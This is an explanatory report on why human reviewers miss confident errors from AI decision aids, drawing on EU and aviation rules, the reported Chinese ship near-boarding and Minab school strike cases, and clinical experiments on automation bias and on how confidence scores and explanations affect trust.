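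Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will legally require high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Developers will also have to take measures against poisoned data and adversarial examples where appropriate. The article doesn't set a maximum error rate or specify when a system must decline to answer.

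The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a military target-recognition aid.

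Aviation guidance is more specific about monitoring. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning systems that assist people or work alongside them, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate and to monitor whether its inputs stay within them. This would catch a camera picture that is too dark or a sensor reading outside its normal range, but not a forged GPS position within the normal range.

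## Whether the person using the aid catches the error

Most fallback plans rely on a person as the last check, either because the aid refers doubtful cases or because someone has to approve its answers anyway. An aid that is confidently wrong doesn't refer the case. Anyone who has to approve the answer sees an ordinary recommendation with a high score, and must notice the error without a warning.

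### Automation bias and reasonable reliance

Crootof (2026) points out in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that automation bias, or accepting a machine's advice without checking it enough, also affects people whose job is to correct the machine. How much checking is enough depends on the aid's record, the stakes and the other evidence.

Suppose an aid identifies 95% of vehicles correctly and an analyst working alone identifies 80%. If she can't tell which of the aid's answers are wrong, she does best to accept them all. Relying on the aid is then reasonable, even though she will repeat its errors in the other 5% of cases. It would be automation bias if she were looking at a clear picture of an empty yard and still passed on the aid's report of a launcher there.

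Let $p$ be the chance that the aid is right, $d$ the chance that a check would reveal an error, $L$ the loss from an uncaught error and $k$ the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,d\,L > k.$$

If the aid is right with probability $p = 0.95$ and a check catches an error with probability $d = 0.6$, the check is worth 3% of the loss the error would cause. The analyst should therefore spend less than two minutes on the check if an error would waste an hour of a colleague's time, but far longer if it could kill people. When an overconfident aid reports 99% and is right 70% of the time, anyone who believes the score will value the check at one thirtieth of its real worth.

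People also reject advice they should take. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

Crootof's main historical example is the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had marked the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet, and the crew fired despite contrary data, such as the aircraft's size. Crootof calls automation bias a primary cause. But the crew also erred by relying on Aegis too little. The US Navy's inquiry found that the system had recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending.

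### Why polished errors are hard to catch

A fluent wrong answer doesn't prompt people to look for a fault the way a blank screen or a garbled sentence does, and its format can make it more convincing.

Suppose 100 claims reach an intelligence office, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. Writing a standard report takes a day of tracing sources, which exposes most of the false claims. The analysts finish reports on 72 true claims and 2 false ones, so 97% of the reports are right. Then the office starts using a chatbot that can write the same kind of report in a minute. Now reports are finished on the same 72 true claims but on 18 false ones, so only 80% are right. The reports look the same as before, so a commander may still trust the format even though it is now a weaker sign that a report is right.

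The text may also leave out the reason for the error. When Linzmayer and Elhadad added a bare false assertion to medical questions, GPT-5.4's responses usually didn't mention it. In those cases, a doctor who read only the response would have had no false statement to look up.

### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) describes how such an error nearly led to an armed boarding. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

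An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up this conclusion in the format of an ordinary intelligence report. That format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

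Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they halted the operation.

All of this comes from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN, two of whom described the preparations for boarding. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* adds that CNN also couldn't determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. As far as we can tell, the chatbot drew a false conclusion from genuine data, and nobody alleges that an enemy forged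 the manifest or any other input.

The analyst missed the error and the commanders acted on the report, but other officials caught the error just in time. The accounts don't give a reason for the closer look. If it was a routine step before any boarding, the military had a working safeguard, though a late one, but if one official happened to be suspicious, a similar report might get through next time. One of CNN's sources claimed that similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community.

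Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* also reports the sources' explanations. Some officials felt that AI was pressuring analysts to produce intelligence faster, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. These are impressions, and CNN's sources gave no error rates by age or workload.

### The school at Minab

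On 28 February 2026, at the start of the same war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a later Bloomberg report on an internal Pentagon investigation counted 123 children among the dead.

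The false information was older than the AI system. The school stood on land that had belonged to an Iranian military base. According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that a fence had separated the building from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures showed a playground and sports markings, but the main US target database still listed the site as a military facility.

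An analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. But the digital tool the analyst used had no link to the official target database, and commanders never received the warning. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

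Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, according to Bloomberg's account as summarised in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. If five reviewers each had an independent 70% chance of catching an error, all five would miss it only 0.24% of the time ($0.3^5$). But if all five start from the same false record and none has a reason to doubt it, the chance that they all miss the error could be close to 100%.

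Two checks might have brought in other evidence. One is target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Vetting is optional under US doctrine, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it for this strike. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The other check is a review by the team responsible for limiting civilian harm. According to Bloomberg's sources, US Central Command had cut this team from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site.

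AI's role is disputed. US forces were using Palantir's Maven system to process intelligence and rank targets. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That doesn't establish that the school was one of them, or that anyone would have treated the site differently without Maven. As The New Indian Express notes, the available reporting doesn't show that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

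In the weeks after the strike, unnamed officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error was more probable, according to Gizmodo. But sources who later spoke to Bloomberg listed heavy dependence on AI among the contributing factors and said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

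Both accounts could be right. Even if Maven didn't create the error, it may have made staff less likely to look for it. If staff assumed that the software was checking the age of the data, and the company considered this the military's job, then nobody was checking. Skipping the check for that reason would be automation bias, though the evidence is second-hand and the Pentagon hasn't published the full investigation. Crootof argues that the main fault lay in the process for choosing targets, whatever AI's role turns out to be. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

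In the ship case, an AI system introduced the false information, and the officials who stopped the boarding went back to the underlying intelligence. At Minab, the false information was already in the target database, so a reviewer who checked the database would have seen it again. To catch the error, the reviewer needed a recent picture or the 2019 note.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Controlled experiments can measure how often people accept wrong advice. Neither case shows this, because the public mostly hears about the disasters and near misses.

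In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed training in the use of AI. Half the doctors received ChatGPT's diagnostic recommendations without planted errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points, so training in AI didn't fully protect the doctors from the planted errors.

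The study had no group that worked without the aid, so the gap mixes two effects. Some doctors may have rejected the wrong advice and then lacked the help that the first group had. Others may have dropped a correct diagnosis because of the advice, and only these doctors did worse than they would have without the aid.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 US hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians first diagnosed some cases alone, then received predictions from either a standard model or a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, always found pneumonia likely in patients aged 80 or older. Some clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had supposedly used.

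| What the clinician saw | Accuracy | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy below their unaided level, so they must have abandoned some diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. This drop in accuracy was about four times as large as the gain from the standard model.

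*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. Like the trial in Pakistan, this study compared only right and wrong suggestions. The effect may also be larger than in a clinic, where a rating has consequences for a real patient.

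### Whether confidence scores and explanations help

In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, the heat maps should have exposed the biased model because they highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis. But showing them to clinicians recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy lost with the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. To recognize an odd heat map as a warning, a clinician has to know how such a model can fail.

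Explanations can even lead people to accept more wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether or not it was right. People find an argument for an answer persuasive, and language models can write one for almost any answer.

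In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict, with a model's help, whether others had a high income. Showing the model's confidence for each case led people to follow it more when the score was high and less when it was low, but their final decisions didn't become more accurate. The researchers suggest that people need knowledge the model lacks to correct it where it is weak.

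That experiment used ordinary inputs, for which the score carried some information. If an input is damaged or spoofed and the score stays at 95%, the same tendency to follow high scores would lead people towards the error. Showing the score could therefore help in routine use but do harm in the cases where the reviewer matters most. Researchers should be able to test this easily by giving reviewers damaged inputs with and without the score.

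Asking people to commit to their own answer first is more promising. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with designs that made people wait for the advice or request it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A busy organisation may therefore switch those designs off.

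### What a human reviewer needs

Having a person in the loop isn't enough to ensure that errors are caught, though a person can be a good fallback. One of CNN's sources complained that there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

The reviewer needs evidence unaffected by the aid's error. A second analyst adds little by reading the same database entry but may add a lot by looking at yesterday's satellite picture. Similarly, a doctor can examine the patient instead of only rereading the report.

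Using that evidence takes time. Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, calculates that US forces hit about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks of the war, which leaves just under three minutes for each. The three-minute figure overstates the rush because it assumes that one person reviewed the targets one after another, when many people worked at once. The daily rate also fell. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

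Staff hours are a better measure. According to Bloomberg's sources, planners had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days before the first strikes. If they had three days and each member of the civilian-harm team worked 12 hours a day, a team of ten would have had about 22 minutes per target. One person would have had about two minutes, hardly enough to compare a recent picture with an old one. The real figures are unknown, but speeding up the rest of the process doesn't give this team more hours.

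In a 2025 Air Force exercise, software took about eight seconds to suggest ten ways to attack a target, while human teams took 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone. Some of the software's options were unworkable. One kind of error was choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. If a person needs two minutes to check each option, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the human teams needed for the whole task. The software still saves time if the operator can stop at the first good option.

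The reviewer also needs the authority to stop the process. The officials in the ship case could halt an operation with aircraft already in the air. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 had evidence, and presumably time, but the analyst's note changed nothing in the target database. A useful objection has to suspend the target until someone resolves the objection.

Errors must also be frequent enough to keep the reviewer's attention. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A very reliable aid also makes errors rare, so improving the aid can make its reviewer worse at catching the errors that remain.

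Airports deal with this by adding images of fake weapons to some of the scans their screeners see. An office that uses a decision aid could similarly add known errors to its reviewers' queue, which would also let it measure how many they catch. The planted errors would have to resemble the confident, well-formatted ones that real aids produce, and the office would need a reliable way to remove any that reviewers missed.

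### How often people err without the aid

The main argument in favour of these aids is that people also make serious mistakes without them. Crootof lists a 2015 US strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people, and another strike in Afghanistan in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. She blames confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret facts to fit what one already believes, and doesn't attribute either strike to AI. She also cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and traced half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification.

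In the mid-2010s, US target data for Syria were already sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. Some targeting experts hope that AI will help, for instance by comparing the target database with public maps and flagging contradictions for a person to examine. Such a comparison might have flagged the school at Minab. The system would only have needed to detect that two records disagreed, not to identify the building.

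The best evidence that a person with an aid can outperform people alone comes from medicine. The Swedish MASAI trial included more than 105,000 women. In one group, software sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas, and radiologists made the decisions. Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in this group than in the group with standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload was 44% lower. False alarms didn't rise significantly. The trial tested routine screening and didn't include deliberately damaged or forged images.

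Pentagon figures in Air Force Times show that human analysts recognised military targets more accurately than Maven, but they also imply that the analysts got roughly one object in six wrong. The figures don't show how analysts perform with Maven's help, which a commander would need to know. They also don't give the analysts' accuracy in bad weather, when Maven did much worse.

Jabbour and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how often an aid can go wrong before people are better off without it. Let $g$ be the share of cases in which the aid performs like their standard model, and suppose it performs like the biased one in the rest. Without explanations, the aid raises average accuracy only if

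$$2.9\,g > 11.3\,(1-g), \quad \text{or} \quad g > 80\%.$$

With explanations, the break-even share of good cases is 67%. These thresholds apply to hospital clinicians working from written cases, and they count every wrong diagnosis as equally bad. Many aids should easily exceed them under ordinary conditions, but thick cloud or heavy spoofing in an airspace could push the share of good cases below break-even within hours, and the person reading the aid's answers might see no sign of the change.
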